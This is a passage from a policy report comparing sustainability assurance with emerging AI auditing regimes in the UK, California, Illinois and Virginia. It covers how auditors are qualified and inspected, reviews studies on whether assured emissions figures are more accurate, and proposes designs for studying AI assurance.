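Keeping developers out of the process would create other problems, because they know how their models fail and which tests are practical, just as accounting firms knew how to plan and document an engagement. It would be better to let developers propose tests and comment on drafts while a public body sets the pass marks. In the chatbot example, the developer could explain how to produce a realistic set of dangerous requests but would have no vote on whether 5% was acceptable.

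AI standards committees could also copy the IAASB's openness. Anyone can look up the board members' employers, read the comment letters and see which suggestions the board rejected. Outsiders generally find it much harder to learn who drafted a clause in an ISO or CEN-CENELEC standard. If SC 42 and JTC 21 published each expert's employer and every comment on their drafts, a hospital buying a certified AI system could check whether the vendor had helped write the requirements.

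## Who may give assurance, and who inspects them

Assurance standards have little effect if nobody checks that assurers follow them. Some firms may cite a standard without meeting its conditions, and clients can't easily tell, because they see the assurer's report and meet a few of its staff but don't see how the firm trains people or reviews their work.

### Qualifying people, accrediting firms and certifying methods

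Suppose the manufacturer has never hired an assurer and wants one for its figure of 100,000 tonnes. It could look for a qualified individual, an accredited firm or a certified method.

Qualifications belong to individuals. A professional body might examine an engineer on combustion, sampling and the rules for counting emissions. The UK government distinguishes professional certification, which people earn by studying a subject, from professional registration, in which an authority judges the skills and experience they already have. Either would keep out someone who couldn't convert litres of diesel into tonnes of carbon dioxide, but wouldn't help if the engineer's employer allowed two days for a job that needed ten.

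Accreditation applies to the organisation. A body such as UKAS examines whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent, and its assessors may watch the firm carry out a job. They could discover that the firm always allows too little time for its work. But they see only a few jobs, and the firm may send its best team to those.

In process certification, a certification body examines the method. For a bias audit of a hiring tool, it might check that the procedure defines "selected" clearly enough for two auditors to get the same ratio. But the manufacturer's assurer could apply a certified method perfectly to the company's list of sites and still miss a depot missing from it.

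A firm could have all of these approvals and still do poor work. To find out, someone has to inspect a finished engagement by reading the assurer's working papers and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An inspector who found no invoices and no record of a site visit would have good reason to think the engineer had signed without doing the work. Some readers will already have relied on the conclusion by then, but the inspection gives the assurer a reason to do the next job properly.

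### Who oversees sustainability assurers

Large American audit firms used to review one another. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, cites Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm. Congress evidently didn't think fear of such a collapse was enough, because in 2002 it created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Many other countries have similar inspectors.

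An accounting firm that assures emissions figures answers to an audit regulator, but the regulator's inspectors concentrate on financial audits, so they may never look at a voluntary emissions engagement. An engineering or certification firm may answer to an accreditation body instead. A consultancy with no accreditation answers only to its clients and the courts.

The FRC (2025) asked for a single UK regime to replace this patchwork, combining standard-setting, oversight, enforcement and market monitoring. The FRC thought the market was working well overall but was concerned about uneven quality. It was also the obvious body to run the new regime because it already regulated audit.

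The UK government's *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability-related financial disclosures* (2026) announced a weaker measure, a voluntary register run by the FRC and open to every profession. Of the 99 respondents to its consultation, 82 supported voluntary registration and none opposed registration of any kind. Their most common worry was a two-tier market, in which unregistered assurers operate without oversight and bad ones face no consequences. The government acknowledged the risk but thought a voluntary scheme was proportionate for such a young market.

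The government had also dropped the Audit Reform Bill, which would have given the FRC a proper legal basis. It therefore asked the FRC to set up an interim register by mid-2026 without legislation. The register would be a public database of assurers, with information about their skills that the FRC had validated. The FRC missed that date, and at the end of July, ICAS's *The UK’s new voluntary sustainability assurance register expected later in 2026* (2026) reported that the register was still in development.

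Until Parliament legislates, the FRC can presumably remove a firm from the register but can't fine it, or demand its working papers unless the firm agreed to this when it registered. ICAEW's *Developing an oversight regime for assurance* (2025) strongly supported voluntary registration but called for effective monitoring by a regulator with real powers.

Even a voluntary register may attract firms because of EU law. Under the CSRD, an EU subsidiary can avoid publishing its own sustainability report if its foreign parent's report covers it and a suitably authorised assurer has checked that report. The UK government believes registered assurers will qualify. A British group with a German subsidiary would then have a practical reason to choose a registered assurer, even if it doubted that registration was a sign of quality.

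EU countries differ in how they treat assurers who are not auditors. France let accredited firms from other professions give the CSRD opinion and put them under the authority that oversees auditors. Italy reserved the work for registered auditors with extra training in sustainability. Italy's rule means every assurer already has a regulator, but it excludes engineering firms and adds to the market concentration that worries the FRC. France's approach is closer to what the FRC wanted. Five respondents to the UK consultation opposed opening the register to all professions, partly because other countries had restricted the work to auditors.

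### The UK's plan for AI assurers

In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government considered the same three approaches (qualifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms) and chose to start by qualifying people.

The government thought it was too early to certify methods because assurers often combine several of them to suit the client, and experts don't yet agree on which work best. A certificate could give the impression that they do. It could also discourage an assurer from improving a method after paying to have it approved. Certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for cybersecurity products, takes six months to a year on average, and an AI developer might replace its model in less time. Many firms also opt out of Common Criteria certification because of the cost.

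Accrediting assurance firms seemed premature for a different reason. AI assurers sell such varied services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. For example, a firm that tests whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons needs different staff from one that reviews a bank's AI policies. The standards an accreditation body would assess firms against are also few and narrow. For now, the government thought it more practical for firms to have their management systems certified, although certification would show only that a firm is well organised.

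UKAS has made progress in one area where a single standard exists. In September 2025 it was assessing bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. UKAS said that seven, including BSI and Schellman, were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. Its assessors were watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, and it had contracted outside specialists.

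This suggests that accreditation can work once the service is well defined, even if the certificates themselves are weak evidence about any particular model.

Qualifying people also has limits. A well-trained auditor with a faulty tool can still reach the wrong answer, and the roadmap cites an estimate that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Some qualifications already exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. The government considered even a regulated professional body premature until someone had worked out what AI assurers need to know.

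That task went to a consortium that launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads an industry advisory group. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute handle related work on measurement and innovation.

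The consortium has a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. In late 2026, about six months in, it apparently hadn't finished any of them. A professional certificate, probably for AI auditors first, can come only after these are finished.

### What practitioners want from certification

The consortium can expect arguments over the details. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. They broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, a good grasp of the law and experience managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is necessary and how to apply it.

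They also disagreed about who should certify assurers. Whoever sets the exam decides who can enter the market. Accountants might ask mostly about evidence and independence, whereas machine-learning researchers might ask candidates to find a hidden flaw in a model. In sustainability assurance, for example, engineers who want to use ISSA 5000 have to show that their quality rules match the accountants'.

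Some interviewees doubted that certification would make assurers' work consistent enough, and some thought that standards narrow what an assurer looks at. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are. The researchers propose separate certification tracks, which would deal with part of the problem. An auditor of hiring tools, for example, could qualify in discrimination law without learning about pathogens.

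Training is another obstacle. According to the roadmap, AI assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Large firms can afford in-house training more easily than small ones, so making a qualification compulsory before good courses exist would probably favour the largest firms.

### State laws on AI auditors

American states have moved faster. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Illinois had already passed a law in July that requires large developers of frontier models to have a yearly audit. The three laws compare as follows:

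| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Auditors that want the state's designation | Anyone who offers audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law | Auditors of frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Eligibility | Expertise and suitable methods, judged against criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration, compulsory from 1 January 2029, with a fee but no exam | "Demonstrated competence", with no licence |
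| Independence | The client can't control the auditor, and the fee can't depend on the result | No relationship that would impair independence, and no auditing of the firm's own work | Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| State's power over auditors | Can suspend or end a designation | Can investigate after a complaint and remove an auditor | No specific power to inspect or remove an auditor |
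| Legal protection for audited companies | A court can take the audit into account | None | None in the audit rules |

None of the three provides for routine inspection of finished audits.

### California's verification organisations and register

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verification organisation. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires organisations applying for designation to explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. The state's Government Operations Agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report what it found in any particular audit.

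The legislature had considered a more ambitious version of the law, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It would have created an AI standards and safety commission, under which auditors could have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no such commission.

The legal protection also weakened. An early draft, as summarised in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, might have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued them over harm. In the final law, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A hospital that used a faulty diagnostic tool could tell the court that it had commissioned an audit, but an injured patient could still argue that the hospital had been careless.

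The change was sensible. A presumption would have made a lenient auditor worth far more to a company, because a clean report might have saved the company from an expensive lawsuit. The state would have given companies that advantage without inspecting their audits.

AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them when they register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must list its certifications, the California laws it audits against and the standards it uses, but a firm with no certifications could still register. The auditor must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it can redact trade secrets. The state publishes this information with a warning that registration is not an endorsement.

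The law has stricter rules for the work itself. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. The report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any serious gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must sign the report and keep the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could apply to the AI developer as soon as the audit ends. A client's former employee who had a major role in the subject matter must wait 12 months before auditing it.

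A licensed accounting firm must still register, but the law treats it as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if it follows its profession's standards. If the agency decides that an accounting firm has broken the law, the agency must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. The board knows how to judge an auditor's independence, but would probably need outside help to judge whether the firm had tested a chatbot properly.

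The register may also miss the audits that matter most. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that neither California's nor New York's frontier model law requires an independent audit. Frontier developers could therefore comply with both laws without hiring a registered auditor.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year before California's register becomes compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although frontier AI has no such standards yet. The developer chooses the auditor, which must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.

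The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for its work. Its report must name the people involved, describe the method and disclose any conflicts of interest, so outsiders can at least look up who did the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

State officials get the redacted copy too. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. An official who suspects that an audit was weak might be unable to see the passages that would show whether it was. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). These penalties give developers a reason to obtain an audit,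 but not necessarily a thorough one.

Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how to license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, whose staff advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislature to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A licence would go further than California's register if the state could deny one to auditors who failed a competence test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license some verifiers, but only for the largest developers.

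### Whether a register can raise quality

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, its representative said that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it had its own reasons to object. But the UK government had a similar concern when it decided not to certify assurance methods yet.

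A public register of AI auditors has some uses. Many companies that claim sustainability assurance don't say who gave it, and a register with registration numbers would make an invented or unqualified AI auditor easier to spot. An auditor that misdescribes its methods also risks being removed from the register. Without a register, an inspector wouldn't know whose work to examine.

California's approach is weak because it relies on complaints. The auditor gives its report to the client, and a client that receives an undeserved clean report has no reason to object. People harmed by the AI system may never learn that it was audited. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation, but a junior tester may not realise that the audit was poor, or may be partly responsible. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools,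 and received two in about two years.

Routine inspection would find much more. Suppose an auditor completes 20 audits a year and does four badly. An inspector who picks three at random has a 51% chance of choosing at least one bad audit, and picking five raises the chance to 72%. The auditor doesn't know which files the inspector will ask for, so it has a reason to take care over all 20. Approving auditors in advance is unlikely to have the same effect, since regular recertification did not keep Gujarat's environmental auditors honest.

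California could build on its existing law, which will require auditors to keep their evidence for ten years and lets the agency adopt further professional standards and regulations. It is less clear whether the agency could use those powers to order routine inspections, because the law mentions investigations only in response to reported violations. The legislature could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

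Funding might be a harder problem. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it would ruin a two-person consultancy that audits hiring tools. A fee based on revenue from AI audits would be fairer, and the state could charge developers for inspections of frontier audits.

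### Where inspectors could come from

Inspectors of frontier audits would need to know enough to notice what an auditor left out. An auditor might keep perfect records of 300 tests, all of which were too easy. An inspector trained only to check that the file is complete would pass the audit, while an experienced red teamer would ask why nobody had tried writing the requests in code.

Such people are scarce, but the state wouldn't need many. If ten developers each had one audit a year and each inspection took 60 working days, inspections would take 600 days a year, or the time of about three full-time inspectors. The work would need more people than that, each working part-time, because one person is unlikely to be an expert in both biology and cybersecurity. There are far more audits of hiring tools, but a statistician could learn to inspect them fairly quickly.

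AI companies compete for the same experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, says the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so governments can also attract some of these experts.

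Former AI company staff would make capable inspectors, but they may own shares in their old employer or hope to return. A state could make them sell the shares and bar them from inspecting audits of that company for a few years. Experts from rival assurance firms would know the work equally well, but their firm could gain business by criticising a competitor, or go easy on one that would inspect it next year.

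California, Illinois and any other state that requires frontier audits would do better to share one inspection team than to compete for the same dozen specialists. Like UKAS, the team could keep a small permanent staff and hire outside experts for particular jobs. Government AI institutes could also lend people who hadn't helped with the audit being inspected.

The inspectors would also need records of the audit. An Illinois developer can protect its secrets by stopping the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. If it did both, the auditor might leave with almost no record of the audit, and an inspector a year later couldn't tell whether the work had been careful. Illinois could instead require the auditor to keep full working papers in a secure room at the developer's offices, with a log to show whether anyone had altered them, and give state inspectors the right to read them there.

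## Whether assured disclosures were more accurate

Readers of an emissions report mainly want to know whether assurance makes the figures more accurate. An inspector can establish that an assurer did its work properly, but the effect on accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows a company's true emissions. *Verifiable Carbon Accounting* (Letmathe, 2026) points out that greenhouse gases disperse after release, and nobody can then trace them to the company that emitted them. An auditor therefore can't check last year's carbon dioxide directly, the way they could count a company's stock of steel.

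Most carbon accounts record only emissions that have already happened, so researchers have had to use stand-ins for the true figure. Letmathe proposes that companies also account for the carbon still held in their fuel and materials, which an auditor could weigh. If the manufacturer's tanks held 1 million litres of diesel in January, it bought 10 million during the year and 500,000 litres remained in December, it should have burned 10.5 million.

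### Five stand-ins for the true figure

| Stand-in | What researchers take as a good sign | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a model's estimate | The company reports roughly what others with its output and industry would emit | An unusually clean factory looks inaccurate, while a figure invented from the industry average looks accurate |
| Corrections to earlier figures | Either more corrections, because someone is looking for errors, or fewer, because there are fewer errors | The number depends on how many errors there were, how hard anyone looked and whether the company admitted them |
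| Level compared with similar companies | The company reports more than its peers, which suggests that it left less out | The company may simply emit more |
| Patterns in the digits | Few figures fall just below a round number or just below last year's total | Honest figures can form odd patterns, and invented ones can look ordinary |
| Later conduct, such as pollution violations | The company has fewer violations | A company can pollute a river and report it accurately |

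Each of these can point the wrong way, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several of them.

### Distance from modelled emissions

*Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) uses a model to predict a company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from its industry and level of production. It rates reported figures as better the closer they are to the prediction. Gelfand reports that assurance improved quality on this measure by 26% for Scope 1 and 34% for Scope 2. If these percentages are reductions in the average gap between reported and predicted emissions, a company that was 20,000 tonnes away from its predicted Scope 1 emissions would be 14,800 tonnes away with assurance.

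The researchers describe the result as an association. A well-run company might both keep good records and buy assurance, in which case the assurance itself would explain little of the accuracy. They tested this explanation in several ways. Assurance of one scope was associated with better figures for that scope only, whereas a generally careful company should have reported both scopes well. Carbon accounting quality also had no link with financial reporting quality. Two other measures, based on survey answers, supported the main result.

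These checks make general carefulness an unlikely explanation, but companies may still have chosen to assure the particular figures they already trusted. For example, a company that has just installed fuel meters may now be confident enough in its Scope 1 figure to have it assured.

The link was stronger where the assurer's work was more thorough. This is some evidence that reasonable assurance could be worth its extra cost, although a company with poor records may be unable to buy thorough assurance.

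Companies with assurance also left out fewer sources of emissions and corrected more of their past errors, which suggests that assurers had found faults in their record-keeping.

The best evidence that assurance caused the improvement comes from the mandates in France, Italy and Spain. When the law requires assurance, companies don't choose whether to buy it, which removes much of the selection problem. In a comparison of the same companies before and after the mandates, their carbon figures improved.

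However, Italy and Spain introduced their mandates together with the EU's new reporting rules, which might have improved the figures even without outside checks. If figures improved just as much at companies in EU countries that adopted the same rules without requiring verification, the reporting rules would explain the improvement.

### What an error correction means

Brian Ballou and three other accounting researchers studied restatements instead, and summarised their findings in *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). They used 2,339 sustainability reports from 42 countries, which KPMG had collected for surveys in 2011 and 2013. Of these, 472 contained a restatement and 848 had assurance.

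The odds of containing an error correction were 1.87 times as high for assured reports as for unassured ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of unassured reports corrected an error, about 3.7% of assured ones would have. Among assured reports, the odds were 2.08 times as high for those checked by accounting firms as for those checked by other assurers.

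These ratios are based on few cases because they cover only restatements made purely to correct errors, which were 12% of the 472, or about 57 reports. The comparison between types of assurer uses only the assured reports among those 57, so a few different cases could change it considerably.

Sometimes the assurer's role is clear. In 2015 Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavours and fragrances, corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and several other items, and said that EY's assurance work had identified the errors. Usually a reader sees only the correction, whose meaning depends on three things:

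**corrections = errors published × share later found × share the company admits**

Assured reports can have more corrections than unassured ones whether or not they were more accurate when published. Suppose 100 unassured reports contain 30 errors, and the companies find and admit 10% of them, making three corrections. Companies that publish 100 assured reports would make six corrections if the reports contained 10 errors and they found and admitted 60%, or if the reports contained 30 errors and they found and admitted 20%.

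When an assurer catches a mistake before publication, there is no later correction for a study to count. If a company corrects a figure that the same assurer had already assured, the assurer missed the error the first time. Ballou and his colleagues partly addressed this problem by looking at later years. They found that accounting firms' clients were less likely to repeat errors, but found no such effect for other assurers.

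### Corrections as advertising

Michelon, Patten and Romi (2018), in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, found a stronger link between assurance and corrections but interpreted it less favourably. They reviewed 1,200 reports that S&P 500 companies published from 2010 to 2014. About 34% of assured reports contained a restatement, compared with about 9% of unassured reports. After they adjusted for differences such as company size and report length, the odds of disclosing an error were 3.77 times as high for assured reports.

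Michelon and her colleagues think assurers may use restatements to win business, since each correction suggests that sustainability data is unreliable and that assurance is the remedy. They point to trivial corrections, some as small as 0.02%. They also found that assurers whose clients had restated figures were more likely to gain clients the following year. Financial auditors have less reason to use restatements this way because restating the accounts makes the earlier audit look bad.

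The evidence for this theory is mixed. If error corrections were good advertising, they should have brought in new clients, but the link was statistically significant only for changes of method and for corrections above 5%. An assurance firm that finds large errors may also win clients because it is good at its job. Trivial corrections also have an innocent explanation, because a company that updates one conversion factor in its spreadsheet may slightly change the figures for every earlier year.

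The two studies also differ on how often errors cause restatements. Errors played a part in about a quarter of the restated reports in Ballou's sample and about two-thirds in Michelon's. American companies may make more errors, but researchers may also classify the same explanation differently. For example, "we have improved our data" could mean that a company found a better method or that it had previously left out a factory.

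### Why assured companies report higher emissions

If unassured companies leave out some of their emissions, they should report lower totals than similar companies with assurance. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) tested this on almost 20,000 yearly Scope 1 figures from listed companies around the world. Companies with assurance reported 9.5% higher carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue) on average. Their intensity then fell by 3.3% a year compared with that of companies without assurance.

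The first estimate is not very precise. It falls to 7.9%, and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, when the researchers don't control for whether companies had set emissions targets. They controlled for country, industry, year and several measures of size, but their main estimates don't compare each company with itself.

Two explanations could account for the 9.5% difference. Suppose two manufacturers each emit 100,000 tonnes. The unassured one leaves out its leased depots and reports about 91,000, while the other's assurer makes sure that its depots are included. The assured company then reports almost 10% more, although both emit the same amount. Alternatively, the assured company may really emit 109,500 tonnes. Investors press it to replace its old boilers, so it hires an assurer and starts replacing them.

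The second explanation accounts more easily for the later fall, because checking a figure doesn't reduce how much diesel a company burns. Assurance might help indirectly by showing managers where their emissions come from, but a company that already planned to cut emissions also has reason to want a credible starting figure.

The timing supports the first explanation. Berg and colleagues also show that carbon intensity rises in the year when companies first obtain assurance. Obtaining assurance doesn't usually make a company's operations dirtier, so at least part of this rise probably comes from more complete reporting. Both explanations may well be true. Companies under pressure may be more likely to buy assurance, and assurers may then find emissions that the companies had missed.

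Higher reported emissions can be consistent with the smaller gap that Gipper, Sequeira and Shi found between reported and predicted emissions. If a company reports 91,000 tonnes and the model predicts 105,000, adding the depots the company left out raises the reported figure and brings it closer to the prediction.

Studies of companies' later conduct have less consistent results. *Assuring Sustainability* (Tan, 2025) examined American companies that published reports between 2000 and 2023. Assurance was associated with lower later emissions and fewer violations of environmental rules among companies with a high environmental impact, but with more violations among those with a low impact. Tan also describes an earlier study by Christensen that found no link between assurance and later lawsuits over sustainability, although only 5.9% of the lawsuits in that sample concerned the environment.

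### Corrections after the SEC's request for comment

In March 2021 the SEC asked for public comment on climate disclosure, a year before it proposed its rule. This gave listed companies reason to think that a regulator might examine their emissions figures. Large private companies that reported to CDP had much less reason to expect that, because the SEC doesn't oversee them.

*Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) compared 439 public and 108 private American companies. It counted a restatement whenever a company changed an earlier Scope 1 figure by at least 5% in a later CDP questionnaire. This method catches changes companies never announced, but doesn't by itself separate corrected errors from changes in how emissions were calculated.

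| Share of companies restating in an average year | Before 2021 | 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Private companies | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The SEC's request raised the yearly chance of a restatement at public companies by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the level of emissions and for fixed differences between companies. Half of the upward revisions in the study exceeded about 22%.

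The yearly chance of a restatement rose by 10.4 percentage points among public companies that had not had their emissions verified in 2020, compared with only about 4 points among those that had. The difference came from upward revisions, which suggests that unverified companies had more understated figures to correct. It also supports the view that missing emissions explain part of the gap in carbon intensity.

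The SEC's request may explain why this result differs from the studies in which assured companies made more corrections. In an ordinary year, an assured company has someone searching for errors, but an unassured company may not. The request gave both a reason to search, so the number of corrections became a better guide to how many errors remained.

The study provides good evidence that the prospect of regulation prompted corrections. Its evidence on assurance is weaker because companies chose whether to have their figures verified. Companies with board oversight of climate issues, very high emissions or many institutional shareholders also made fewer upward revisions, and they may have kept better records for reasons unrelated to their assurer.

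### Where assurance didn't help

*Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2026) examined 480 prominent climate controversies between 2012 and 2021, which gave the companies involved a strong motive to understate their emissions. It compared the companies' reported Scope 1 emissions with a model's predictions and found that companies tended to report too little in the four years after a controversy. Understatement was concentrated among companies that had not taken expensive steps such as investing in cleaner technology, so the lower figures are unlikely to reflect real cuts.

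These companies also became more likely to buy assurance after a controversy, but the assurance reduced the understatement only when the board oversaw climate matters. An assurer may find a missing invoice fairly easily but have trouble challenging a manager who deliberately chooses the most favourable estimate the rules allow. Understatement was indeed greater at companies that relied more on estimates and had complicated groups of subsidiaries.

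The same researchers found that companies were selective about restatements. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, if the manufacturer buys a factory, it should add the factory's past emissions to its own earlier totals so that the purchase doesn't look like an increase in emissions. If it sells the factory, it should subtract those emissions from the earlier totals so that the sale doesn't look like a cut. Companies were more likely to restate in years with mergers and less likely to do so in years when they sold businesses, so a restatement can follow the rules and still be part of a misleading pattern.

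Digit patterns also don't suggest that assured disclosures were more accurate. *Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality* (Myllymäki, Pham and Sihvonen, 2026) used Benford's law, which predicts how often each first digit should appear in many kinds of data. About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1, and fewer than 5% with 9. Figures from companies with external assurance departed further from this pattern than figures from companies without it. Assured companies were also more likely to report emissions just below the previous year's.

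The researchers suggest that such companies may be under more pressure to show progress, or may have more complex operations that are harder to measure. Neither explanation means assurance made the figures worse. But if assurance reliably removed this kind of manipulation, one would expect the opposite result.

### Accounting firms and other assurers

Most of the studies that compare types of assurer, including Ballou's, favour accounting firms. *Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2024) found in data from 32 countries that accounting firms' clients corrected more past errors than other assurers' clients. In the digit study, clients of the Big Four had fewer irregularities than other companies with assurance.

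Michelon and colleagues found no such advantage in the United States, where assurance by accountants and assurance by consultants were equally strongly linked to error corrections. But accounting firms assured only 64 of the reports in the sample, so a moderate difference would have been hard to detect. Only consultants' clients were significantly more likely than unassured companies to correct amounts below 5%. This could mean that consultants check small amounts more carefully, or that accountants are used to ignoring differences that wouldn't matter in a financial audit.

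Tan found mixed results. High-impact companies that used accounting firms for assurance later had lower emissions, but using an accounting firm was associated with fewer environmental violations only among low-impact companies.

It is also unclear whether the financial auditor has an advantage over another accounting firm. Ruiz Barbadillo and Martínez Ferrero found better assurance when one firm did both the financial audit and the sustainability assurance, but Bentley-Goode and colleagues found little difference in reporting quality. Any benefit from already knowing the client may therefore be small or depend on how researchers measure quality.

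Companies that hire accounting firms may differ from those that hire engineering consultancies, and more corrections don't always mean more accurate figures. Ballou's team also advised accounting firms to use its findings to persuade clients to keep buying assurance, and two of its four members held professorships named after EY and Deloitte. The findings may still be right, but their commercial value is a good reason to test them more directly. Researchers could give both kinds of firm the same emissions records with ten planted errors and count how many each found.

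### How strong the evidence is

| Evidence | Design | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates in three EU countries, from Gipper and colleagues | The same companies before and after a legal change | The best causal evidence that assurance improves figures, though reporting rules changed as well |
| Corrections after the SEC's request, from Aobdia and colleagues | Public and private companies before and after the request | Causal evidence about regulatory pressure, but only an association for assurance |
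| Smaller gap from modelled emissions | Companies that chose assurance compared with others | An association, with useful checks against other explanations |
| Higher carbon intensity, from Berg and colleagues | Similar companies with and without assurance | An association that fits both understatement and selection |
| More error corrections, from Michelon and colleagues and Ballou's team | Reports with and without assurance | An association whose meaning is unclear |
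| Digit patterns and later violations | Companies with and without assurance | Indirect and inconsistent associations |

Judging by these studies, assurance probably makes emissions figures somewhat more accurate, mainly by catching omissions and careless mistakes. There is much less evidence that it would stop a company that wants to understate its emissions. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the 26% and 34% figures depend on a model and on how well the researchers accounted for companies' choices.

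None of the studies measured error directly by recalculating a sample of assured and unassured figures from meters and invoices, and none assigned assurance to companies at random. The Gujarat experiment did use random assignment, but it compared ways of choosing and paying auditors, not audited plants with unaudited ones.

The evidence is also mostly about greenhouse gases. In Michelon's sample, 286 restatements concerned environmental data and only 35 social data, mostly accident rates. There is therefore little evidence on whether assurance improves claims about working conditions or human rights, which resemble many claims about AI more closely than emissions data do.

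### What a study of AI assurance would need

No comparable study of AI assurance appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest may be the New York State Comptroller's review of 32 companies that the city had already reviewed under Local Law 144, which found many more possible violations than the city had. But that tested the city's review and didn't show whether audited hiring tools had more accurate published ratios.

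AI researchers could check a developer's claim by retesting a saved copy of the model, an advantage over researchers who study emissions. Suppose a developer states that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a second team using the same method finds that it refuses 94%. The difference of five percentage points is a fairly direct measure of error, which nobody has for a manufacturer's reported emissions. This check would work only for claims specific enough to test.

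A fair comparison also needs claims that nobody has assured. Under the White House accord, all six signatories are due to have an external auditor by the end of the year, so researchers can't simply compare those with an auditor to those without. They could compare claims within each company. If a developer planned to publish 40 testable claims about a model, researchers could pick 20 at random for assurance and have a second team later test all 40. Better management couldn't explain any difference in accuracy, because the same managers would be responsible for both groups.

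The timing of the lottery would affect what the study measured. If it took place after the developer had finished its draft, the study would measure how many errors the assurer caught. If the developer knew the result before it started writing, it might take more care over the 20 claims it expected someone to check. Researchers could separate the two effects by holding the lottery before drafting for half of the models and after drafting for the other half.

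If 20% of unassured claims and 10% of assured ones were wrong, the study would need about 200 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of 400 is around 67 claims from each of the six companies, and the study would need more if errors at the same company tend to have the same cause. Hiring tools would be easier to study because there are far more of them and the impact ratio is simple to recalculate.

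Corrections would be more informative if developers recorded them in a public register. Each entry could show the original claim, the exact model version, the corrected claim, who found the problem and whether the original claim had been assured. The register would also need to distinguish claims that were wrong when published from those that became wrong after an update. Assurers could keep the developer's first draft so that researchers could count the errors assurers caught before publication.

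Incident records would show whether developers that made accurate claims also had safer systems, but they could mislead in the same way as restatements. A developer with good monitoring might record 40 harmful incidents while a careless one noticed only 10. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting incidents that customers or independent security researchers discovered, and by adjusting for how many people used each system. Even then, they would learn little about catastrophes, which are too rare to compare.

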